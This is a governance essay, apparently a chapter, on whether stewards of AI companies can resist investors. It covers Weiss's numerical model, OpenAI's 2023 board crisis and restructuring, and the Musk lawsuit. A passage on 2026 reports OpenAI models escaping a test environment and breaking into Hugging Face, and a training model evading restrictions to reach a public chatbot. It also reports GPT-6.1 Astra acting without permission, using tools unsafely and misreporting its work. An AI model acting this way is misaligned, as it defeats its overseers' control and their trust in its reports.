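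The chapter also predates Anthropic's listing and treats traditional shareholders as almost no threat to a private AI company. Anthropic now has the scattered public shareholders that Hart and Zingales had in mind, although its founders' 50.1% of the vote should make a hostile takeover very difficult.

### What a threat can make a good steward do

Weiss uses a numerical example to show how such a threat works. A startup is developing its first product, and its steward wants exactly what is best for society. The product's net social value, meaning its expected benefit to society minus its expected harm, is *V*. A safety feature would raise this by 10 but make the product somewhat less profitable. The startup is nearly out of cash, and its only investor doesn't care about the product's social value. The investor threatens to end all funding unless the startup releases the product immediately,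 without the feature. If the startup closes, the net social value is zero.

| *V* without the feature | Value with the feature | Steward's choice if free | Steward's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release (0) | Don't release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Don't release; the startup closes (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

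When *V* is −15, the product is harmful even with the feature, so the steward refuses to release it whatever the investor says. At −5, the product would be useful with the feature but harmful without it. The investor's threat rules out the feature, so the steward lets the company close. At 5, the product is worth having even without the feature, so the steward gives in, and society gets 5 instead of 15.

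The same reasoning works for any value of *V*. A free steward can achieve *V* + 10 or zero, whichever is larger, while a steward under threat can achieve *V* or zero. The difference is what the threat costs society:

loss = max(*V* + 10, 0) − max(*V*, 0)

The loss is zero when *V* is −10 or lower. It rises steadily to 10 as *V* increases to zero, then stays at 10 however valuable the product is. It never exceeds the value of the feature, because the steward can always refuse to release a product that would do more harm than good.

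A perfectly aligned steward can still stop a harmful product, but an investor can push it into releasing a beneficial product with weaker safeguards, or make society lose that product altogether. The steward in the last row might look corrupt or insincere to an outsider because it dropped a safety feature when an investor told it to. Weiss points out that it may simply have made the best choice it had.

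He concludes that formal control can mean much less than it seems to, but in his example it still helps society. If the investor controlled the board and released the product without the feature in all three cases, society would get −15, −5 and 5. With a steward under threat, it gets 0, 0 and 5. The steward's legal power leaves society better off by 15 in the first case and 5 in the second, and makes no difference in the third. It helps most when the product is most dangerous, which is presumably when the "Not for Private Gain" signatories most wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to have it.

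This argument depends heavily on counting closure as zero. If the startup's later products would be worth 8 to society, a steward facing a *V* of −5 would do better to release the harmful product, for a total of 3, than to let the company close. A steward who believed that a more reckless rival would replace the company could reason the same way. It would then release a harmful product with good intentions, and the investor would barely need to threaten it.

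### If another funder might step in

The startup in the example has nowhere else to go for money. Weiss accepts that informal influence is weaker where a company depends less on its investors, but his example doesn't cover that case. It is easy to extend. Let *p* be the probability that another funder turns up in time and accepts the safety feature. A steward who refuses the investor's demand then gets *V* + 10 with probability *p*, and zero otherwise. One who gives in gets *V* for certain. The steward should therefore refuse when

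*p*(*V* + 10) > *V*

When *V* is 5, *p* must be above one third. When *V* is 1, a chance of one in ten is enough, because the steward is risking little. When *V* is 40, the chance must be better than 80%. A steward therefore has less reason to gamble on getting the feature when the product would do more good without it, and may give way most readily over the products that matter most to the public.

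An investor's refusal sends a bad signal to other funders, which reduces *p*. Suppose the steward has a 50% chance of finding another funder while the dispute is private, but only a 20% chance once the investor has walked away. With *V* at 5, giving in is worth 5, while refusing is worth 7.5 at the first probability and 3 at the second. The investor's refusal thus changes the steward's best choice, even though the product and its risks have not changed.

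The amount of money also affects *p*. Many funders could replace a $10 million investment, but very few could replace one of $10 billion. Weiss observes that investors reportedly pressed harder for changes to OpenAI's structure as its need for capital grew. The same formula applies to other sources of influence if *p* is the chance of replacing a data centre, a founder or a research team. For some of these, *p* may be close to zero.

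### Whether the investor would carry out the threat

The example leaves out that an investor who lets a startup close also loses its own stake. Suppose the investor needs to put in another $20 million, and its shares would then be worth $60 million if the startup releases the product immediately or $50 million if it adds the safety feature first. If the steward gives in, the investor comes out $40 million ahead. If the steward holds firm, the investor would do better to pay for the feature and come out $30 million ahead than to carry out its threat and get nothing.

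*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes threats of this kind from warnings. A threat is a promise to do something one would rather not do, made in the hope of never having to do it, whereas a warning only describes what it would be in one's interest to do anyway. If the feature reduced the value of the investor's shares to $15 million, the investor would lose money by paying another $20 million, so its refusal would be a warning that the steward should believe. Investors' demands are therefore most credible when safety is expensive.

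This casts doubt on the second row of the table. When *V* is −5, the steward would rather close the company than release the product without the feature. An investor who understands this gains nothing by threatening the steward, and should pay for the feature if the product would still make a profit. Society loses the product only if the investor misjudges the steward or the feature makes the product unprofitable to fund.

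When *V* is 5, both sides would rather make a deal than close the company, and each knows this about the other. Either might give in. Schelling argued that logic alone can't settle a contest like this, because each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to accept. The investor wins in the example on the assumption that it will carry out its threat.

Investors can make such a threat believable. A venture firm deals with many startups, and if it backs down once, other startups may expect it to back down again. Its other holdings also make the loss of one company easier to bear. A technology firm may have more to lose than its stake, because its own share price can depend on its position in AI. Samsung, which had neither strong AI of its own nor a startup partner, lost more than $120 billion in value as investors worried that it was falling behind, according to *Amoral Drift in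 AI Corporate Governance*. But a technology firm that can hire a startup's staff might recover much of what it would lose if the startup closed.

Founders and staff may make the most credible threats to leave, since they take their skills with them. But an employee whose wealth is tied up in unsold shares can't take that value along, so they may be bluffing too, unless a rival offers to make up the loss.

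### Whether only a fundamentalist can resist

Weiss concludes that aligning a steward's interests with society's doesn't fully protect the steward from this pressure. Full protection would require the people in charge to be "fundamentalists" about safety and ethics, who would put minimising risk above everything else. He thinks such people would be bad for society. In the last row of the table, a fundamentalist would let the company close and lose a product worth 5. If closing was the safest option, a strict enough fundamentalist might refuse even the version worth 15.

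Schelling's work suggests that a steward could also have ordinary values and still be unable to give in. He describes a man who wants to buy a house worth $20,000 to him. Before negotiating, the man makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth. Because he has given up his freedom to offer more, a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

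Yale, Schelling's university, gave its teachers similar protection with a rule against changing recorded grades. Even the most soft-hearted teacher had nothing to fear from an angry student, because she couldn't change his grade.

A steward might copy this by adopting a rule that bars the company from releasing a model before it passes certain tests, and that nobody can waive at short notice. If the investor would rather pay for the tests than lose its stake, it has no reason to make the threat. Society would then get 15 in the last row, and the steward wouldn't need extreme views to achieve it.

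But the rule can deter the investor only if the investor knows about it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005*, which explains why Schelling shared that year's prize, says that a party can gain strength by "overtly worsening its own options", and a private resolution isn't overt. The rule must also be in place before the investor commits itself. If the investor has already promised its own backers that it will put in no more money before a release, both commitments can be kept only by closing the company.

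The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling noticed that the seller of the house could pay the other party to the bet a modest sum to cancel it. Anthropic's failsafe might be a similar way around its trustees. An investor who couldn't persuade the trustees might try to persuade shareholders to change the trust's powers, although that would take a large supermajority.

Even a perfect commitment is risky, because the steward gives up the option of settling for 5. If *p* also includes the chance that the original investor backs down, the earlier threshold still applies. With *V* at 5, committing is worthwhile only if the chance that somebody will pay for the feature is better than one in three. A commitment can improve those odds when the investor is bluffing, but it can't make an unprofitable product worth funding.

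Venture firms also have a bargaining advantage over a steward who serves only one company, because they deal with many startups. Schelling thought that a union negotiating with many employers can stake its reputation more convincingly than an employer who deals only with that union. The professional stewards Weiss imagines would each serve several startups, so they could point out that giving in to one would weaken them with the others.

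### The "hybrid governance trap"

Weiss treats a steward as a sincere negotiator with little bargaining power. Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, think the problem is the company's structure itself. Besides accidents, they worry that this structure may affect the quality of public knowledge, because people increasingly rely on AI models for legal research, medical advice and teaching. In their view, for-profit companies can grow quickly but may let that quality decline, while nonprofits keep to their mission better but struggle to raise money. They argue that companies that combine the two, such as OpenAI, have the limitations of both without the strengths of either, a condition they call "dual incoherence".

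Levine-Schnur and Ofir summarize their argument in *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). When a company combines a nonprofit and a for-profit, the nonprofit half lacks the open governance, enforceable limits and commercially independent board that hold a traditional charity accountable. The for-profit half faces neither the threat of takeover nor the clear duties to investors that discipline an ordinary company. Directors meant to protect the public have no money, staff or shareholders to support them, while people closer to the investors run operations and allocate resources. Levine-Schnur and Ofir call this "fiduciary fragmentation". Star chief executives make it worse, because their power comes from investors, the media and loyal employees, and formal rules barely limit it.

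On this view, the nonprofit mainly makes the business look respectable. Similarly, Weiss suggested in his earlier summary that these structures might work better as public relations than as a way to enforce a commitment to safety.

The point about resources is strong, because directors without their own staff have to rely on management for information. The claim that neither half effectively constrains the other goes too far. Under the Delaware terms, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a release, and Weiss's example shows why that power could be valuable even to a steward that loses most other disputes. Much of the evidence for the trap also comes from Altman's dismissal and return, a single episode from before OpenAI reorganised.

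Levine-Schnur and Ofir also argue that either OpenAI's charitable commitments were genuine and the company broke them, or they were always secondary to its commercial ambitions. That choice seems too stark, because a steward could be sincere about its commitments and still give up a little in each funding round when the alternative was to lose the company. The result for the public might be much the same as under an insincere steward, but replacing the steward with a more sincere one wouldn't help.

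They expect the trap to become harder to escape as a company grows. By the time OpenAI was worth $500 billion, with thousands of employees and Microsoft closely involved, too many people stood to lose if it was taken apart. Their preferred alternative is Apertus, an open model developed by two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre. Apertus shows that a developer can do without venture investors, but not that such a developer could match the spending of OpenAI or Anthropic.

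### How much power investors really have

All these arguments could overestimate investors' power. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* points out that market pressure favours profit-seeking companies on average and over long periods, but this doesn't mean investors can dictate a particular decision in the short term. Investors often fail to stop companies they own from ruining themselves, as happened with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The post suggests that their power varies with the company, the decision and the time available, and that some AI developers may have largely escaped it.

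A developer that investors are competing to fund has a high *p*, so it has little to fear from any one of them. Anthropic was in roughly this position early on, when, according to Weiss, it raised ten to twenty times the normal amount for a startup at its stage. Its stock market listing may have strengthened that position, because it can now raise money from thousands of shareholders, few of whom are large enough to attach conditions. It still needs data centres and researchers, and selling shares to the public doesn't make either easier to replace.

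## What happened when stewards came under pressure, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's history offers real examples of stewards under threat, unlike Weiss's invented one. Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, which made private emails, texts and sworn testimony public. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, accused them of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of these documents. Musk's lawyers chose them to support his claims, so they probably contain more evidence of Microsoft's pressure on OpenAI than of any resistance to it.

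### Microsoft's leverage before the crisis

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. It got no seat on the nonprofit's board but, according to an internal OpenAI memo, it did get a say over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure. These needed approval from whichever partners had contributed most of the outside money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The nonprofit could therefore run the business on its own but needed Microsoft's agreement to reorganise it.

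Microsoft's money also came in instalments. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman told her in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. According to her notes from the time, Altman told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI to reach that figure before Microsoft invested up to $10 billion more. OpenAI expanded its sales effort. The arrangement looks much like the staged financing that Weiss describes, although the evidence is Murati's account of what Altman said Microsoft wanted. The reported condition was also a revenue target rather than a demand to drop a safety test.

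OpenAI's directors were badly placed to notice whether commercial pressure was affecting safety. The board had authority over OpenAI's products, but two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. Altman described the release as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. The release may well have looked minor at the time, but ChatGPT went on to transform the company.

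### Five days in November 2023

A year later the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora, were independent.

Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He waited until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

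On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They had told Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, only the night before. She warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The board's public statement said little more than that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman and several researchers resigned from the company within hours.

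Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to run OpenAI without Altman. Sutskever recalled a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He said he opposed it and the other directors were more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately. The board also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. In the earlier formula, the directors were trying to raise *p*, their chance of replacing the people threatening to leave.

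By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary to employ those same people, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. GeekWire reports an estimated cost of about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. The lower figure is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees.

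By the end of Monday, 747 OpenAI employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back (*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, The Irish Times, 2023). Sutskever joined the threat and said that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (*Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). The three independent directors still had a majority, and at first they refused to resign. Investors also pressed them to resign, though there is much more evidence about Microsoft than about the others. Nadella told the press that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would want changes to OpenAI's governance (*After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, Jones, 2023).

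The directors gave way on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. In return for the old directors' resignations, Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, though he did in 2024, and a committee of the new board hired a law firm to investigate his dismissal.

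### Why the directors gave way

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said the offer made the employees' threat to leave far more credible and gave Altman more power to demand his job back. Employees with valuable unsold shares might otherwise have been bluffing, but Microsoft was prepared to cover their losses.

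The offer also changed what would happen if the directors refused to take Altman back. In Weiss's example, closure is worth zero, but if OpenAI had closed, many of its staff would have carried on the same work at Microsoft. Suppose the directors thought that OpenAI under Altman would be worth −3 to society, while the same people at Microsoft, with no steward, would be worth −8. They should take Altman back, even though they would have refused if closing OpenAI had ended the work.

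During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. The staff letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, criticized the board for a similar remark. This position is defensible for a charity with a duty to humanity, since destroying a dangerous company could be better than letting it continue. But it depends on the danger ending with the company, which Microsoft's offer made unlikely.

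The board's dependence on Microsoft and the staff helps explain its defeat, but the directors also justified themselves badly. In their letter, employees complained that the directors had given no written evidence for their allegations despite many requests, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation either, and called the board's handling of the affair "amateur city".

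Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Much of his memo relied on information from Murati, and he had not checked her claims with several of the other people involved. He had also misjudged the staff, not expecting them to feel strongly either way. His criticism warrants some caution because he had changed sides during the crisis and still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified.

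The board may have had a better case than it managed to present. Murati later testified that Altman was at times deceptive and would tell different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If she had said this to employees that weekend, fewer of them might have signed the letter.

Some employees signed out of loyalty. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to support them and say they would resign. The first resignations came on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so the offer can't explain the whole revolt. Money was probably also a motive, given how much employees' shares were worth. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, told the jury in Musk's case that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected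 to care even less about safety.

We can't tell from the letter how much each of these motives mattered, but a steward would need a different response to each. Better evidence might have persuaded employees who were merely confused, but it would have done little for those who feared losing a fortune. Someone like Campbell needed to believe that OpenAI could survive without Altman. Most plausibly, the board made several mistakes when its dependence on other people left little room for them.

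The crisis supports Weiss's claim that informal influence can defeat formal control. It fits his example less well, because the dispute was about whether the directors could trust Altman, not whether OpenAI should release a particular product. It is therefore a more direct test of a steward's power to dismiss a chief executive than of its power to refuse a release. Some critics think the stewards overreached.

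### Who chose the new directors

Microsoft had no right to choose OpenAI's directors, but Altman consulted Microsoft executives about board candidates while negotiating his return. In texts that GeekWire later published with the names restored, Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board for 14 years. He testified that both had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

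Musk's lawyers presented this as proof that a profit-seeking company had picked the people who were supposed to control OpenAI on the public's behalf. According to GeekWire, Nadella replied that Altman's side had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, said the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors.

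Both sides' accounts can be true. The old directors held the legal power of appointment, but they were using it to end a crisis that Microsoft could make much worse. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, since Summers joined even though its president, Brad Smith, thought him too risky. But before that was settled, Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept the arrangement, which suggests that their views mattered.

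Microsoft's criteria for suggesting directors are more troubling for stewardship than its influence alone. When asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Experienced business leaders may be very good at that, but a steward's job is to prevent harms that the company could survive.

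### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

The next challenge came from investors and lasted more than a year. In 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a funding round that was reportedly conditional on a new corporate structure. In December it announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to refuse, but it was outsiders who argued publicly against the plan, in the "Not for Private Gain" letter of April 2025 and elsewhere. The next month, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

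The reversal shows that investors could not simply dictate OpenAI's structure. It is weaker evidence that the steward could resist them, because two attorneys general were deciding at the time whether to object. The events of 2023 may also have affected the outcome, since three of the directors who had confronted Altman were gone and he was back on the board.

OpenAI still needed to restructure in some form, because it wanted money from investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank. GeekWire found that this financing depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. Microsoft could block the restructuring with the approval right it had obtained in 2019. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that his company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board, but that the restructuring needed Microsoft's approval.

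The two companies signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September and completed the deal on 28 October. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and the deal removed the caps on Microsoft's profits. Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new cloud business first, which made it easier for OpenAI to use other providers. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI therefore depended less on any one supplier of computing power, but it had promised far more money to several of them.

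The nonprofit lost bargaining power in the process, because its board can no longer cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI has reached AGI. Only an independent panel can now make that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides. How much the nonprofit gave up is disputed. Musk's lawyer argued in court that a 2023 agreement had already extended Microsoft's access to AGI technology.

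People also disagree about whether the nonprofit kept control. GeekWire describes it as a minority shareholder in a company it once controlled. Taylor testified that it remains in charge, even though its 26% stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's 27%. Taylor is legally right, because the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns. But the nonprofit may have lacked the means to use that power. Nadella said he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026.

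On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case without settling the issues above. Musk pledged to appeal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI in the High-Stakes Trial*.

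According to Fortune (2026), Musk needed to show that his early communications with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, and that the two men had violated it by weakening the nonprofit's control. Both questions bear directly on stewardship, but the case failed on timing, so the verdict settled neither. Gonzalez Rogers also limited what lawyers could ask about the 2025 restructuring, which took place after Musk sued, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. OpenAI's victory therefore does not establish that its steward has enough power.

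### Pauses and a changed pledge in 2026

In 2026, competition and the behaviour of their own models put the most pressure on both companies' safety commitments. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing dangerous models. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

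A steward's legal powers offer little protection against this kind of pressure, because trustees may still worry that pausing would only let a more reckless developer get ahead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may have sincerely supported the new policy for that reason. It may also have objected and lost, or heard about the change too late to influence it. Without knowing which happened, one can't count the episode as a failure or a success for the trust.

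In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. That month Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

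OpenAI stopped work again the following month. On 20 September a model in training got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company ended the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most powerful models, and any use of them with outside tools, until it had added more safeguards.

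A few days later OpenAI cancelled the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists honesty among the tests the model failed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

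Mint's account and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* both quote Jain, who is an employee. Neither mentions the OpenAI Foundation or its Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a release. The committee could still have played a part in the cancellation, since it could have reviewed the test results privately.

OpenAI might have held the model back even without a steward, because its managers had their own reasons to do so. Customers are unlikely to want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before and said more were coming soon, so customers would still have something new if it cancelled this one. It was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman had just endorsed a call from Anthropic's leadership for the industry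 to slow down.

GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a risk to the public, but unlike the release in the $100 billion example, it could also have hurt the company's shareholders. When caution serves both groups, even ordinary managers have a reason to be careful, so it is very hard to tell what difference a steward makes.

Stewards could still have influenced these decisions without giving an order. If OpenAI's managers expected the committee to reject the model, they might have withdrawn it first to avoid an embarrassing refusal. An effective committee might therefore give as few orders as a powerless one. Records of what the committee asked for, and whether managers changed their plans in response, would help show which kind it was.

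Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic does not solve this problem, because both had stewards when they paused training. The two companies also faced similar risks in the same few months, and each knew what the other was doing. A much more revealing case would be one where managers wanted to release a profitable model, the steward refused, and investors or staff then tried to change the steward's mind.

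## Whether a disinterested steward judges risk better than a founder

Suppose a steward refused to release a profitable model, and neither investors nor staff could change the steward's mind. The public would gain only if the steward was right about the model's risks. A steward with no money at stake has one less reason to get such a decision wrong. But people also make honest mistakes, and a founder who helped build the model may make fewer of them.

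### Conflict costs and competence costs

To compare stewards with founders, Weiss adapts a test from corporate law, set out in Goshen and Squire's *Principal Costs* (2017), which is about investors and managers. Goshen and Squire argued that investors also do damage when they take control, often because they understand the business less well than the managers they overrule. They were responding to the many scholars who had focused on disloyal managers and wanted to give investors more power over them. Whoever is in charge can cause conflict costs by acting selfishly and competence costs by making honest mistakes. The best structure for a company minimizes the total of these costs, and it varies from company to company.

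Weiss treats managers as agents of society rather than of investors, although legally they are not society's agents. A manager whose bonus depends on sales may release a product that hurts the public, and that harm is a conflict cost. A manager who wants to protect the public may still release a harmful product because she underestimates its risks, or hold back a good one because she overestimates them. Both mistakes are competence costs. By this test, the best person to control an AI company is the one with the lowest total of conflict and competence costs.

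Conflicts of interest should be a small problem for stewards, because they own no shares and investors don't appoint them. Weiss, whose doubts are about stewards' competence, thinks these protections are imperfect but that hardly anyone would deny they help.

### Technical skill and policy skill

Weiss divides competence into technical skill, which means understanding how a product works and how it might get out of control, and policy skill, which means seeing what it could do to society. How much each matters depends on the product.

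He imagines an AI system that controls nuclear missiles and chooses targets by a method nobody can inspect. Losing control of it would obviously be terrible, but working out how likely that is takes technical skill. A program that makes personal music playlists may use a simple algorithm, but it takes policy skill to ask whether steering listeners away from unfamiliar artists could reinforce cultural biases.

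A steward who understands society well might therefore judge the playlists better than a founder would. But Weiss thinks outsiders are unlikely to match founders' technical skill, even with the same training, because founders have spent months or years on the problem. Directors are also further from the work. Taylor has said that his job as chair of OpenAI's board is "really not around day-to-day operations but governance". Founders' technical advantage is greatest with groundbreaking technology and in a startup's first months, when outsiders have no product to examine.

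Founders can explain the technology to a steward, but the steward has to decide whether to believe them. Suppose they say, correctly, that a new feature is safe. A steward who can't check this, and who knows that the founders will profit from the feature, may suspect that money has biased their judgement and block its release. Weiss expects more of these mistakes when the gap in skill is larger and the steward trusts the founders less.

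Founders' warnings about a product are easier for a steward to believe than their reassurances. If founders who stand to profit from a product call it dangerous, the steward has no obvious reason to doubt them. As long as founders are willing to give such warnings, their advice should help a steward avoid releasing harmful products more than it helps the steward avoid blocking safe ones.

Weiss concludes that profit-seeking founders might make better decisions where safety depends mainly on technical skill. He doesn't quantify the harm from either ignorance or profit-seeking, though, so it is hard to tell how much ignorance would outweigh a steward's better motives.

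### How many mistakes a steward can afford

As a rough illustration, which is not Weiss's, suppose a company develops ten products. Eight would each be worth 10 to society, and two would each be worth −30. An insider knows which are which, but he profits from every release, so he ships all ten. Society gets 80 − 60 = 20.

A steward wants to release only the good products but misjudges each one with probability *e*. On average it blocks a fraction *e* of the good products and releases a fraction *e* of the harmful ones, so society gets

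80(1 − *e*) − 60*e* = 80 − 140*e*

A perfect decision-maker would achieve 80. The insider falls 60 short, all from conflict costs, while the steward falls 140*e* short, all from competence costs. The steward does better when *e* is below about 43%.

If the harmful products are worth only −10 each, the insider achieves 60 and the steward 80 − 100*e*. The steward now has to be wrong less than 20% of the time to do better than the insider.

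| Steward's error rate | Steward's total, harmful products worth −30 (insider: 20) | Steward's total, harmful products worth −10 (insider: 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 66 | 70 |
| 20% | 52 | 60 |
| 30% | 38 | 50 |
| 40% | 24 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 |

In general, a steward does better than the insider if its error rate is below the total harm from the bad products divided by the sum of that harm and the total benefit from the good ones. The more severe the harms, the more often the steward can err and still do better. If each harmful product were worth less than −40, a steward that refused everything would do better than the insider.

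This weakens the argument for founders based on the missile system. Judging the system takes technical skill that a steward may lack, but the possible harm is so large that a steward could make many mistakes and still be safer than someone who would install it regardless.

The insider's knowledge doesn't help society in this example because he ships every product regardless of what he learns. Founders are better judges of risk only if they act on what they know. If a founder would hold back one of the two products worth −30, because he worries about catastrophe or expects lawsuits, society gets 50, and a steward does better only by erring less than about 21% of the time. If the founder would hold back both, no steward could do better. A founder's motives can therefore matter as much as his expertise, and they are harder to check.

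The outcome also depends on which mistakes a steward makes. A suspicious steward might block both harmful products but also five of the eight good ones. Society would get 30, which is still more than the 20 it gets under the insider when the harmful products are worth −30 each. A trusting steward who approves whatever the insider recommends would block no good products, but society would get the same 20 as under the insider.

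### Tallarita's question

The steward in the example at least tries to do what is best for society. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, questions whether independence is enough to ensure this. Soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Altman, he accepted in *Harvard Business Review* that directors are less likely to follow investors' wishes if investors can't dismiss them. But he asked, in a passage that Weiss quotes, "are they more likely to choose what is best for society?"

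Tallarita thought directors would also need some incentive to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions, according to Board Agenda (2023). Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, adds that pay schemes meant to reward executives for pursuing social goals have not worked well.

A steward's lack of a stake may therefore reduce conflict costs, but it may also raise competence costs if having nothing to gain makes her less willing to spend time reading test results. A strong sense of duty or concern for her reputation might be enough to make her read them.

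Tallarita also wanted directors with more "cognitive distance" from AI developers, meaning that they see the technology's risks differently. He suggested that the board which dismissed Altman might have had too little distance because it included many AI experts, and that the business people who joined afterwards might not add enough. This is in tension with Weiss's concern about technical skill. A career AI researcher will understand a safety test better than a retired judge, but may also share the developers' assumptions about which tests are worth running. A board probably needs some members of each kind and enough time for them to debate.

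### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board had technical expertise in 2023. Its members included Sutskever and Toner, whom Courthouse News describes as an AI safety researcher. But by the former directors' accounts, the board lacked information. Toner testified that she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter. "I was used to the board not being very informed," she said, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who reported on the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

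She had made more serious allegations on a podcast two years earlier (Fortune, 2024). She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. She also said he hadn't told them that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. If so, the board lacked information about his possible conflicts of interest as well as about safety.

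McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed OpenAI's legal department saw no need for an internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo, according to a press report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Musk's lawyer put a similar allegation to Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits. Schizer replied that if the allegation was true, a board could not accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

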